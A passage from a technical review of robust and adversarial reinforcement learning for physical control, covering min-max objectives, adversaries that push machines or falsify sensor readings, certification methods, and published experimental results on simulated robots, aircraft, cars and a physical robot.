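which holds only while V is less than β. As the price rises towards infinity, the adversary stops pushing and the equation returns K = 0.618.

| Price of disturbance, β | K | Undisturbed cost (× squared starting error) | Worst-case amplification of disturbance energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| 8 | 0.680 | 1.63 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
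| 2 (limit) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The undisturbed cost is (1 + K²)/(2K − K²), and the amplification is 1 + 1/K². For these values of K, the most damaging disturbance is a steady push. Under a steady push of 1, the ship drifts until its correction cancels the push, at an error of 1/K. The cost per step is then 1/K² for the error plus 1 for the correction. A larger K holds the ship closer to its course but spends more effort correcting errors when nothing is pushing. Above K = 1, the ship overshoots, and alternating pushes do more damage than a steady one.

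A little robustness hardly worsens performance in calm conditions here. With a penalty of 4 on the adversary's energy, the controller performs 3.4% worse in those conditions than the ordinary optimum and reduces the worst-case amplification by 24%. At the limit, it performs 24% worse and reduces the amplification by 45%. Lee and colleagues prove bounds for linear systems in which the performance loss shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the penalty, and they find that the loss stays small in systems that are easy to control in every direction. Penalizing the adversary's energy and capping it are two forms of the same restriction, and their algorithm searches for the penalty at which the adversary uses exactly its permitted energy.

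Below a price of 2, no controller can meet the bound, because the adversary can always find a pattern of pushes that adds more to the cost than the price deducts, and can scale that pattern up without limit. Every controller then has an infinitely bad score, so the scores can't be used to choose between them. A hard limit on force can have the same effect. If the ship can correct its position by at most 1 metre per step and the adversary can push it 1.5 metres, the adversary can drive it at least half a metre further off course at every step under any controller. Pinto and colleagues likewise observe that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the controller from achieving its task. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, address this by having the adversary maximise the ratio of cost to squared disturbance, which gives it less reason to push as hard as it can. The ratio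 resembles the amplification in the table, but they don't claim an H-infinity guarantee.

### Limiting a safety cost separately

All of these objectives put safety and performance into one number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that a controller with a collision penalty of 100 points may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more elsewhere. A constrained Markov decision process therefore keeps two totals, the return J_r and a safety cost J_c, and looks for

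max over π of J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the permitted cost. A common method subtracts λ(J_c − d) from the return and adjusts λ during training, raising it while the controller exceeds the limit. The designer then sets the limit, and training finds the penalty needed to meet it.

J_c is usually an expected cost in the simulator, so it can be low even when a few episodes have a very high cost. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) notes that a controller can also satisfy the limit in a simulator and violate it on the real machine. The robust version of the problem maximises the worst-case return and requires the worst-case cost to stay within the limit. *TCRL* (2026) applies this idea to false sensor readings by limiting the highest safety cost that any perturbation within the budget can cause over the episode.

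Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, set the stricter requirement that the machine stay safe at every state it visits. This is possible only from states in what they call the robust invariant set, where some controller can keep the machine safe whatever the adversary does. The car in the earlier braking example needed 14.2 metres to stop, or 17.4 with worn tyres. If it is 16 metres from an obstacle and the adversary can reduce its grip to the worn-tyre level, it is already outside the set, even though it has not yet collided. Li and colleagues' method maximises return while keeping the car inside the set, but if the car is outside, it tries to minimise the safety violation regardless of return. It trains one adversary against safety and another against performance, which makes sense because the disturbance that delays a car most may not be the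 one most likely to cause a crash.

### What the guarantee rests on

The min-max objective guarantees that if the real machine behaves like some member of U, the controller's expected return on it is at least the minimum over U. The guarantee doesn't cover machines whose behavior falls outside U. Grand-Clément shows that when engineers estimate U from data, the controller achieves its guaranteed return with at least the probability that U contains the true dynamics.

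Suppose each of the ship's corrections takes effect one step late, so that x(k+1) = x(k) − Kx(k−1). With K = 0.618, the error oscillates and shrinks by about 21% per step. With K = 1, the most robust setting in the table, it oscillates forever. The H-infinity bound still formally holds, because the delay can count as a disturbance, but it only limits the cost per unit of disturbance. Since this disturbance never dies out, the bound doesn't limit the total cost.

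The guarantee also depends on finding the true minimum over U. If a trained adversary reduces a controller's return from 100 to 60, the worst-case return is 60 or lower, and a better adversary might reduce the return to 20. Keivan and colleagues similarly report that their estimates of worst-case amplification from simulated data are typically too low.

Lee and Lee's experiments illustrate both conditions. They trained controllers to balance a simulated two-link pendulum on a cart while an adversary pushed it with a force of up to 5, then tested them with constant pushes. Their own controller never fell at forces up to 2, but it fell in 8% of episodes at a force of 4 and in 78% at a force of 6, above the training limit. A controller trained by Pinto and colleagues' method, with the same limit of 5, fell in at least 54% of episodes at a force of 4. Its adversary could have chosen that push,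 and the other controller's results suggest that most of the falls were avoidable. The falls alone do not show whether the adversary never found such pushes or the controller never learned to resist them.

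## Adversaries that push on the machine

Most work on training against physical disturbances starts from Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, which Pinto and colleagues published in 2017. Their adversary applies forces to chosen points on a simulated machine. It could instead share the controller's motors, which they compare to a student and an instructor fighting for control of a dual-control car. Choosing points independently of the motors lets the designer target known weaknesses, such as the foot of a hopping robot.

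### Taking turns to learn

The controller and the adversary are separate neural networks that start with random weights. In the first phase, the adversary's weights stay fixed. The simulator runs a batch of episodes with both networks acting, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the controller as if the adversary were part of the physics. After a set number of updates, the controller's weights are fixed, and the same algorithm trains the adversary on its own forces and the negated rewards. The two phases then repeat.

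The adversary has to keep learning because a controller can overfit to a fixed one. If the adversary always pushed a pole to the left, the controller could learn to lean the pole to the right in advance, and would then be worse prepared for a push to the right.

The trained adversaries' tactics were fairly easy to interpret. When the cart was still and the pole was tilting, the adversary pushed in the direction of the tilt. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay beneath the pole. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, because the cart could slow down.

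### The original experiment

Pinto and colleagues used five tasks in MuJoCo, a simulator of jointed bodies. One was balancing a pole on a cart. In the other four, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged robot (the walker or the half-cheetah) had to move forward. They trained 50 controllers per task from different random starting points and compared them with controllers trained by the same algorithm without an adversary.

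With nothing disturbing the machine, the adversarially trained controllers had a higher average return on every task except the pole, where the two groups performed similarly. The best controller from each group gives a more mixed picture:

| Task | Best return, trained without an adversary | Best return, trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
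| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The higher average on the swimmer and the hopper therefore probably came from fewer poor training runs. That saves effort, but an engineer who can do 50 runs will discard the poor ones anyway.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against each finished controller, and the adversarially trained controllers performed better. They also changed the machine's mass on four tasks and the friction on three. This was a held-out test, because the adversary had only applied forces during training and neither property had varied. Adversarial training gave higher returns across most combinations of mass and friction. However, the baseline controllers had trained without disturbances, so the experiment does not show whether a trained adversary is better than random pushes.

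### Forces in place of modelling errors

A short calculation shows why practice against forces can help with a change in mass. Suppose the simulated machine has mass m and the real one has mass m′. A motor force F accelerates the real machine by F/m′. The simulated machine accelerates by the same amount if an extra force w acts on it, where

(F + w)/m = F/m′, so w = −F(1 − m/m′).

If the real machine is 25% heavier than the simulated one, w is a fifth of the motor force and opposes it. If it has half the mass, w equals the motor force and acts in the same direction. An adversary that applies such forces prepares the controller for a heavier or lighter machine without changing the simulated mass. It can also imitate a change in friction. For example, the hopper's adversary reduced the foot's grip by pushing upwards while the foot was on the ground.

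The substitution fails if the adversary can't produce the force that the error would cause. Its budget may be too small. With a limit of 5 newtons, it can't fully imitate the 25% increase in mass once the motor force exceeds 25 newtons. It may also lack information it needs. If each command takes effect one step late, the equivalent force is the previous command minus the current one, and the current state may not reveal the previous command. Finally, it may push in the wrong place or direction. In Lee and Lee's two-link pendulum task, the adversary pushed sideways on the upper link. One test doubled the upper link's mass and halved the lower link's. The two methods that used those pushes in training had the highest costs of the six compared (6.17 and 6.75), while a method whose adversary acted through the motor had the lowest (1.65). A heavier upper link also presses down harder on the lower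 one, which a sideways push may not imitate well.

Some errors have no equivalent force. A push on a car can simulate a slippery road, but not a false speed reading or a ladder in the lane.

### When the adversary wins too early

Alternating updates do not guarantee that either network learns a good policy. The adversary often learns faster, because one well-timed push can topple a walking robot, whereas walking takes a long sequence of coordinated movements. Without a limit on its force, the adversary can increase its reward by pushing harder, until the robot falls within a few steps every time it starts. The controller then has almost nothing to learn from, because all its actions turn out equally badly. The adversary already receives a high reward, so changing its policy would gain it little.

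In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted a simulated walker's state at 50,000 randomly chosen training steps. With an unrestrained adversary, many of the points showed a low, tilted torso that was barely moving forward, which means the walker was spending much of its training on or near the ground.

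The problem is worse when rewards are scarce. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) includes a sparse-reward task in which a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright. Pinto and colleagues' method did notably badly on it, because the adversary could easily keep the controller from ever being rewarded.

Adversaries can also distort the controller's estimates of future return. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common training algorithm, uses the lower of two networks' estimates because a single network tends to overestimate the return. Wu and colleagues found that adversarial pushes can drive the two estimates far apart. If the true return is 80 and the estimates are 95 and 65, the algorithm uses 65. Persistent disagreement therefore makes good actions look worse than they are.

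### Confining the adversary to the motors

One remedy is to let the adversary act only through the machine's own motors. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proposed two versions in 2019. In the first, the adversary's command replaces the controller's at random, for example in one step out of ten. In the second, the machine executes a weighted sum of the two commands, such as 0.9 times the controller's plus 0.1 times the adversary's. If the controller commands full power forwards and the adversary full power backwards, the motor delivers 80% forwards. This approach limits the adversary's influence by design, but Lee and Lee consider it better suited to errors in the commands than to lasting disturbances of the dynamics. A crosswind, for instance, can push an aircraft in a direction that no single control surface does.

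It can also greatly reduce performance in ordinary conditions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with TD3, a standard algorithm, and with TD3 trained under random errors in its commands. The table gives whichever of Tessler and colleagues' two versions scored higher.

| Training method | Ant, no attack | Ant, strongest attack | Half-cheetah, no attack | Half-cheetah, strongest attack |
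|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5,548 | 719 | 9,745 | 2,941 |
| TD3 with random errors | 5,330 | 2,130 | 11,167 | 2,902 |
| Adversary acting through the motors | 705 | 56 | 1,461 | 676 |
| Nie and colleagues' method | 6,228 | 2,853 | 12,088 | 3,228 |

On these two robots, training with the adversary removed most of the nominal performance and gave no protection. On the walker, it raised the return under the strongest attack from 740 to 1,070, but training with random errors raised it almost as much, to 1,064.

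Nie and colleagues replace the separate adversary with a network that estimates the return if every future command is altered in the most damaging way within a fixed limit. To update this network, the algorithm searches around the next command for the alteration that gives the lowest estimate. The controller then maximises a weighted mix of this worst-case estimate and the ordinary one, so training always gives some weight to performance without alterations. The improvement on the ant is large, but on the half-cheetah under the strongest attack, the method gained only about 290 points over plain TD3, less than the reported spread of either score. That attack also uses the same kind of worst-case estimate as the training, although the researchers trained a new one for each controller.

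### Several adversaries, or one that improves slowly

A controller trained against one adversary may learn to withstand it but stay weak against others. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky and colleagues, 2020) proposes training against several adversaries, so that a tactic that beats only one of them is not enough. Training the additional adversaries takes more simulation. Lee and Lee, Wu and colleagues, and Reddi and colleagues did not include populations in their comparisons, so their results can't show how this approach ranks against other remedies.

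Another option is to strengthen the adversary gradually. In Reddi and colleagues' method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), the adversary begins by pushing at random. The probability of each push is proportional to exp(−J/α), where J is the return the controller would get after that push and α is the temperature. Suppose one push would give the controller a return of 80 and another a return of 90. At a temperature of 100, the adversary picks the more damaging push 1.1 times as often. At 10 the ratio is 2.7, and at 1 it is about 22,000. QARL lowers the temperature in small steps while keeping the controller's expected return above a set threshold.

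The researchers tested this on 15 MuJoCo tasks, with ten training runs each. When they removed the adversary and changed properties such as mass and friction, QARL's average return was 48.7% higher than that of SAC trained without an adversary, compared with 10.1% higher for Pinto and colleagues' method and 11.7% higher for a method that strengthens the adversary on a fixed schedule.

Starting with weak pushes was not enough on its own. Reddi and colleagues also built a version that raised the adversary's maximum force in response to the controller's progress, much as QARL adjusts the temperature. Its average return was 3.3% lower than SAC's. Strong but aimless pushes may be more useful early in training than weak but skilful ones, although the experiment does not isolate the reason.

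In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it from the side. The controller trained with Pinto and colleagues' method converged on a poor policy. QARL's controller learned to anchor itself with one leg while walking with the others, and it withstood wind four times as strong as in training.

### Giving the adversary less reason to cause a fall

Wu and colleagues change the adversary's reward so that it gains less from attacking a robot that is already in trouble. Their method, called RACER, adds a risk score R(s) to the usual negated reward:

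adversary's reward = −(r + R(s))

Each part of R(s) measures how far some quantity has passed a safe limit. If the torso should stay above 1 metre but is at 0.6 metres, and this part has a weight of 2, the adversary loses 0.8 points at that step. RACER also penalises disagreement between the two return estimates, in proportion to their size. In training on the walker, weakening the attacks in risky states gave higher returns than leaving the attacks unchanged, and strengthening them made training much less stable.

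The evidence that the finished controllers are more robust is weaker. Wu and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished controller on four tasks, and RACER had the highest average return on all of them. On the walker it scored 300, compared with 258 for Pinto and colleagues' method and 254 for QARL. But each method had only five training runs, and judging by the reported standard deviations, RACER's lead over the next-best adversarial method was at most about 1.4 standard errors on any task. On the hopper, its average was 190 with a standard deviation of 191, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method as having low sensitivity to its random starting point.

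A more basic objection for safety-critical uses is that a penalty for risky states steers the adversary away from the states just before a fall, where recovery skills matter most. Wu and colleagues answer that a robot learns little from states it can't recover from. That is reasonable if the limits in R(s) mark where recovery becomes impossible, but if they are too cautious, the controller will miss practice it needs.

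Lee and Lee's ratio method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), needs no list of risky states. If J₁ is the total cost and J₂ the total squared force, the adversary follows the slope of the logarithm of J₁/J₂,

∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂

where ∇ means the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the adversary's weights change. Doubling every force quadruples J₂, so it pays only if the cost more than quadruples. Taken literally, the ratio would also reward an adversary for hardly pushing at all, because the cost of an episode stays above zero as the force shrinks to nothing. Lee and Lee add 1 to each denominator to keep the update stable, which should also weaken that incentive.

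They trained 20 controllers per method. On the double pendulum, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force level. At a force of 4, its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for Pinto and colleagues' method. At 6, beyond the training limit, the costs were closer, at 7.29 and 8.01, and the difference is marginal given the variation between runs. CoDRA also had the lowest cost in 8 of the 9 combinations of link masses. With no push, its cost was 0.08, a thirtieth of the cost for the standard algorithm trained without disturbances. Since a fall adds 10 points to the cost, some of the other controllers had probably not learned to balance reliably in the 100,000 training steps. Part of CoDRA's lead may therefore come from learning the basic task better.

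On the single pendulum, an easier task in which a fall did not end the episode, CoDRA was not the best by any of the main measures:

| Training method | Cost with no push | Cost at a force of 6 | Cost at the worst mass setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Randomised masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Pinto and colleagues' method | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
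| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

On the double pendulum, random pushes gave lower costs than Pinto and colleagues' adversary at forces up to 2 and in 8 of the 9 mass settings. CoDRA did better still against forces, with a cost of 0.62 at a force of 2, compared with 2.54 for random pushes. But averaged over the mass settings, its lead over random pushes was too small to distinguish from chance. An unrestrained trained adversary can thus be worse than random pushes, and even a restrained one may add little when the mass changes. On the single pendulum, however, random pushes had the highest cost of all the methods at the worst mass setting.

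### Wrong aerodynamics on a small aircraft

Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) made a more realistic comparison in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*. They simulated a 4.9-kilogram uncrewed aircraft flying figure-eight paths at about 21 m/s in steady winds of 3 to 7 m/s, plus gusts. The simulation included sensor noise and control delays.

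Their adversary adds errors to the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning moments, rather than applying forces directly. The researchers used flight data to set limits on the size of the errors and how fast they can change. Changing the coefficients imitates a modelling error more faithfully than a free push does, because the resulting force grows with the square of the airspeed, as it would on a real aircraft. At 21 m/s, an error of 0.05 in the lift-related coefficient would add about 9 newtons, a fifth of the aircraft's weight.

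The researchers trained some controllers against this adversary and others with random errors within the same limits. They trained four controllers for each setting and flew each one 1,000 times. The adversary in these tests had trained against a separate conventional controller, so it was not tuned to either group.

| Training errors | Training iterations | Mean distance from path (m) | Largest distance from path, average (m) | Control effort |
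|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 | 6.67 |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 | 5.16 |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 | 5.56 |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 | 5.01 |

Adversarial training was the worst choice after 100 iterations and the best after 500. The difference is clearest in the largest deviations, which averaged below 6.8 metres for all four controllers with long adversarial training and at least 6.9 metres for all eight trained with random errors. Each adversarial iteration uses about twice as much simulation because it also simulates flights to train the adversary. The extra simulation probably does not explain the result, since the random-error controllers tracked no better with five times as many iterations.

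Marquis and colleagues also trained a controller against the adversary for 1,000 iterations and compared it with a conventional one designed from equations. Under adversarial errors, the trained controller averaged 2.77 metres from the path, compared with 5.96 for the conventional one, and its largest deviation averaged 8.02 metres, compared with 12.12. They caution that the results depend on their formulation and tuning, and they leave flight tests to future work.

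### From simulated tasks to real plant

All of these experiments were run in simulation. The pole on a cart has a state of four numbers, and the half-cheetah's has 17. The tests mostly vary a few properties the simulator already represents. On a real ship or turbine, delays, wear, sensor faults and changing loads occur together, and the adversary cannot reproduce some of them with the forces it can apply. The aircraft study is the closest to practice because its simulation was built from measurements of a particular aircraft and its error limits came from flight data. An engineer working on another machine would need similar measurements to set the adversary's budget, and these may not exist for conditions the machine has never operated in.

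The tests are also too short to measure rare failures. CoDRA's double-pendulum controllers never fell at a force of 2, but they were tested for only 1,000 episodes, 50 for each of 20 controllers. Even if those episodes were independent, the true fall rate could still be about one in 330, which is hundreds of times the rate for Uesato and colleagues' median humanoid.

The rankings do not transfer well even between simulated tasks. CoDRA led on the double pendulum but not on the single one, and training against an adversary that acted through the motors improved results for the walker but made them much worse for the ant. A plant engineer therefore has little basis for choosing a method from published scores alone. Training with random disturbances within the same limits takes less computation and is a useful first comparison. A trained adversary is worth the extra computation only if it produces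 a better controller on the engineer's own machine model, under disturbances that neither method used in training.

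## Adversaries that alter sensor readings

A force applied to the car cannot imitate a false speed reading, so an adversary that attacks the sensors has to change the controller's inputs without acting directly on the car. Zhang and colleagues formalised this as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses the same model.

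At each step, the adversary replaces the reading of the machine's true state s with a false reading s̃ within ε of s. The controller takes the action π(s̃), and the next state and reward depend on that action and on s. The budget ε usually limits the change to each reading separately. For example, with camera images and ε = 3/255, the adversary can shift every pixel by up to three brightness levels. Training uses the min-max objective, where the adversary can now use any rule for choosing false readings within the budget.

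Suppose the adversary can alter the speed reading of the braking car from the earlier example by 1 m/s and its distance reading by 1 metre. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the car needs 14.2 metres to stop. The adversary reports 15.7 m/s, which implies a stopping distance of 12.5 metres, and places the pedestrian a metre further away. A controller that brakes at the last safe moment would therefore brake about 2.7 metres too late.

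False readings do harm only by changing the controller's actions. If the controller brakes hard at every reading the adversary can produce within its budget, the attack has no effect. A controller can protect itself by varying its actions less between nearby readings, or by avoiding situations where a wrong action does great harm. Liang and colleagues illustrate the second option with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both are safe without an attack, but even a small deviation on the route near the bomb could be fatal.

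Undefended controllers can be extremely vulnerable to altered readings. Liang and colleagues' standard controller for the video game Pong won every point in ordinary play but lost every point when an adversary could change each pixel by three levels. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, attacked a simulated highway driver that receives 25 numbers as input. They used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every reading by ε in the direction that increases the network's loss. The collision rate rose from 0.03 to 0.50, and in a merging task from 0.01 to 0.69. Passing the readings through three filters and averaging the results reduced these rates to 0.09 and 0.02 without retraining the controller, although the attack was not adapted to the filters.

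### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues' first defence adds a smoothness penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + κ · [max over s̃ of D(π(s), π(s̃))]

D measures how much the controller's choice of action differs between the true and false readings, and κ weights the penalty. The algorithm needs the largest change in action that a false reading within the budget can cause, but it doesn't need an adversary that plays through whole episodes.

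Finding that maximum exactly is usually too slow, so the algorithm calculates a range that must contain it. The simplest method is interval arithmetic. If two readings each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, a unit that subtracts one from the other gives a result between −0.2 and 0.2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the action. This range contains every action the adversary can cause, but it may also contain actions the adversary cannot cause. For example, if two units copy the same reading and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic still gives −0.2 to 0.2.

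A smoothness penalty is a limited defence. A braking controller has to switch from coasting to braking somewhere, and a strong penalty could weaken that response. The penalty is also calculated separately for each step, so it doesn't steer the controller away from the bomb.

### Training a learned adversary alongside the controller

Reinforcement learning can also train this kind of adversary. The adversary observes the true state and chooses a false reading at each step, so it can plan ahead. For example, it can nudge a car slightly off course now so that a later false reading does more damage. Zhang and colleagues' second defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the controller and this adversary in turn, much as Pinto and colleagues do with an adversary that applies forces.

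ATLA roughly doubles the computation and the number of simulated steps. The adversary's task may also be harder than the controller's, especially with camera images, where the adversary has to choose a value for every pixel.

A simulated walker trained with PA-ATLA, a later version with a stronger adversary, earned a high return under attack by hopping on one leg. Liang and colleagues, whose own walker lowered its body instead, suggest that the hopping may be a sign of overfitting to that adversary.

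### Estimating the worst return without an attack

Liang and colleagues' method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), estimates the damage an adversary could do without training one. It first uses the kind of bounds described above to find A(s′), the set of actions that false readings could produce in the next state s′. It then trains a network Q to predict the worst-case return, using the target

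r + γ · [min over a in A(s′) of Q(s′, a)].

Suppose the predicted worst-case returns in the next state are 80 for braking, 60 for coasting and 10 for accelerating. If false readings within the budget can make the controller coast but not accelerate, the target uses 60. If they can also make it accelerate, the target uses 10. The low value then carries back to earlier states, so the controller learns to avoid approaching a dangerous situation as well as making the final mistake.

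WocaR trains the controller to favor actions with both a high ordinary return and a high worst-case return. It also keeps the smoothness penalty but multiplies it by the gap between the predicted returns of the best and worst actions in each state. In Pong, this gives the penalty more weight when the ball is near the paddle.

The table gives average scores in BankHeist, another video game, with a budget of three brightness levels. RADIAL, an earlier method, trains the network using bounds on its outputs.

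| Training method | No attack | Ten-step gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,308 | 0 | 102 |
| Smoothness penalty | 1,245 | 1,176 | 489 |
| RADIAL | 1,178 | 1,176 | 508 |
| WocaR | 1,220 | 1,214 | 754 |

All three defences look nearly perfect under the gradient attack, but the learned attack cuts the scores of two of them by more than half and WocaR's by 38%. With no attack, WocaR scores about 7% lower than the ordinary controller.

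On simulated robots, WocaR's main advantage is that it needs fewer training steps. It took half as many as the methods with learned adversaries on three robots, and three quarters as many on the fourth. On the walker, its return under the strongest attack was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's. WocaR's estimate of the worst-case return followed the trend of the actual return under attack during training, but the estimate is a neural network's prediction and doesn't prove that the return can't fall further.

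### Tested and certified robustness

Even a trained adversary may miss the worst case. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the return can't fall below some level, for any false readings within the budget. If the best known attack reduces a controller's return from 100 to 70 and a certificate guarantees at least 40, the worst case is between 40 and 70. All the scores in the BankHeist table come from tests, so a stronger attack could lower them.

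Some certificates guarantee only the choice of action at a single step. Liang and colleagues point out that an action certified this way may still lead to a state where later attacks do much more harm.

A proof that a controller is safe in closed-loop operation must cover every state the machine could reach. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, works out every action the controller could take under false readings, and calculates a set containing every possible next state. These sets tend to grow as errors accumulate and the calculation adds its own approximations. If they grow too much, the proof fails even when the controller is safe.

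### Passing whole sets of readings through the network

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train controllers so that these sets stay small. Their algorithm passes every reading within the budget through the network at once, as a zonotope, which is a shape described by a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A zonotope can record that two quantities share an error. In the earlier subtraction example, both copies of the reading are 1 + 0.1β with the same β, so their difference is correctly zero.

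The output is a set of possible actions. During training, the simulated machine carries out the action at the centre. Each update to the controller moves the centre towards a higher return, as in ordinary training. It also shrinks the set by penalising the logarithm of its width, which pulls every possible action towards the centre. A version of the algorithm that needs more computation also passes the sets through the network that estimates returns.

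Wendl and colleagues tested this on small control tasks, including a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and a drone that moves only up and down. They could verify the resulting controllers at budgets up to nine times larger than for ordinary controllers. They also tested three methods that train on individual false readings. Two of these improved performance against the attack used in their own training, but none improved the certified return over ordinary training.

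That last comparison favours set-based training to some extent, because a poor certificate can come from a loose calculation as well as a vulnerable controller, and set-based training directly shrinks the sets that the calculation has to follow. However, the advantage extends beyond one verification program. All four programs that the researchers tried, including some that don't use zonotopes, could verify the set-based navigation controller, while only two could verify the ordinary one. The researchers' own program took 2 seconds for the set-based controller and 423 seconds for the ordinary one.

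The networks had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units. Current verification programs can't produce closed-loop certificates for the more complex MuJoCo robots, so the evidence for those robots comes from attacks. The set-based drone controller climbed more slowly. The version of the algorithm that needs less computation can do worse than ordinary training when the budget is small or zero. Like other worst-case guarantees, the certificates hold only for the machine model they assume.

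### Driving and power-grid studies from 2026

An adversary that falsifies the readings at every step may teach a car to be cautious all the time. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in the preprint *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* that driving risks are concentrated in a few moments, and they limit their adversary to five attacks per 30-step episode. The adversary chooses when to attack and a target acceleration for the car. A gradient search then looks for a small change to the readings that would make the controller choose that acceleration.

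The game is not zero-sum, because the adversary is rewarded only for collisions while the controller's reward combines speed and safety. Because attacks are rare, the algorithm stores attacked steps in a separate memory and draws half of each training batch from it. Chae and colleagues did something similar with collisions. A smoothness limit applies only to the attacked steps.

The researchers call the method criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL). They tested it on a simulated left turn across traffic. The table gives the percentage of turns completed without a collision. DARRL is an earlier method that trains with attacks at every step.

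| Training method | No attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.07 | Average speed, no attack (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 12.97 |
| SAC with a safety limit | 96.3 | 68.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 | 12.68 |
| DARRL | 81.7 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 34.8 | 12.73 |
| CARRL | 100 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 61.3 | 10.98 |

The preprint's main claim is that CARRL reduces the collision rate by at least 22.66%. This figure is in percentage points and comes from the largest budget, where CARRL still crashed in almost 39% of turns. CARRL had an advantage because it had trained against the same kind of attack used in these tests and the other methods had not. When there was no attack, it also drove 15% more slowly than PPO, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction came from general caution rather than better handling of false readings.

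Wei and colleagues also tested attacks at every step. CARRL had fewer collisions than a version trained on such attacks but completed slightly fewer turns, so more of its episodes must have ended with neither a completed turn nor a crash.

*TCRL*, which limits the worst-case safety cost, considers false readings that build up over time. Its adversary can change the error only by a limited amount at each step, but that limit grows as the attack continues. A slowly drifting position sensor has a similar fault. Training estimates the worst-case cost much as WocaR estimates the worst-case return. It also discourages predictable patterns in the reward, which an attacker might exploit.

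The tests used a simulated ball and a simulated car, each with two movement tasks. The table gives the average safety cost under two attacks, for *TCRL* and for a controller trained against the second attack.

| Task | Gradual attack, *TCRL* | Gradual attack, other controller | Highest-cost attack, *TCRL* | Highest-cost attack, other controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 3.84 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 8.58 |
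| Ball, run | 1.56 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 4.58 |
| Car, circle | 2.38 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.74 |
| Car, run | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Each controller did better against the attack it was designed for. Without an attack, *TCRL* earned 7 to 17% less reward than the undefended controller. In all four tasks, it earned more reward under the gradual attack than with no attack, although the attacker was partly trying to reduce its reward. The gradual attack was therefore not the worst possible attack on reward.

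*Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Amiri, 2026) proposes a method called RADAR. It uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to model how the effects of an attack spread over time. The attacks must respect the physics of the system, and training enforces a safety limit while optimizing the worst-case return. In tests on lane keeping and grid voltage control, Amiri claims up to 35% higher worst-case reward and over 80% fewer safety violations than strong alternatives, with little loss of nominal performance. These claims come from a preprint, and the 35% figure is a best case, so they are weak evidence that the method would protect a working grid.

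### Accuracy lost on a physical robot

In the earlier example of the drifting ship, a small gain in robustness reduced performance only slightly in calm conditions. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) reports a much worse trade-off on a physical robot that follows a human operator about a metre away. One neural network uses camera images to recognise the gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another turns 541 laser distance measurements into one of seven movement commands. Both learned from labelled examples, as in imitation learning.

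The researchers trained the camera network with budgets of zero, one and two brightness levels and tested it in seven scenarios. It misread 2 gestures each with budgets of zero and one, and 18 with a budget of two. People can't see a change of two levels, yet training with that budget was enough to make the robot unreliable.

For the laser network, the researchers required that the robot never choose to move forward when an object was within 20 centimetres. They trained networks to meet three increasingly strict versions of this rule, using interval arithmetic to prove compliance. The ordinary network completed all seven test scenarios, while the certified networks completed five, four and none as the rule became stricter.

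The researchers found false laser readings that made the ordinary network command the robot to drive forward when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead. The certified networks were immune to this, but a robot that never drove forward would also satisfy the rule. Lechner and colleagues argue that this kind of training pushes errors to just outside the region covered by the rule. Consistent with this, the two milder certified networks failed only while driving forward.

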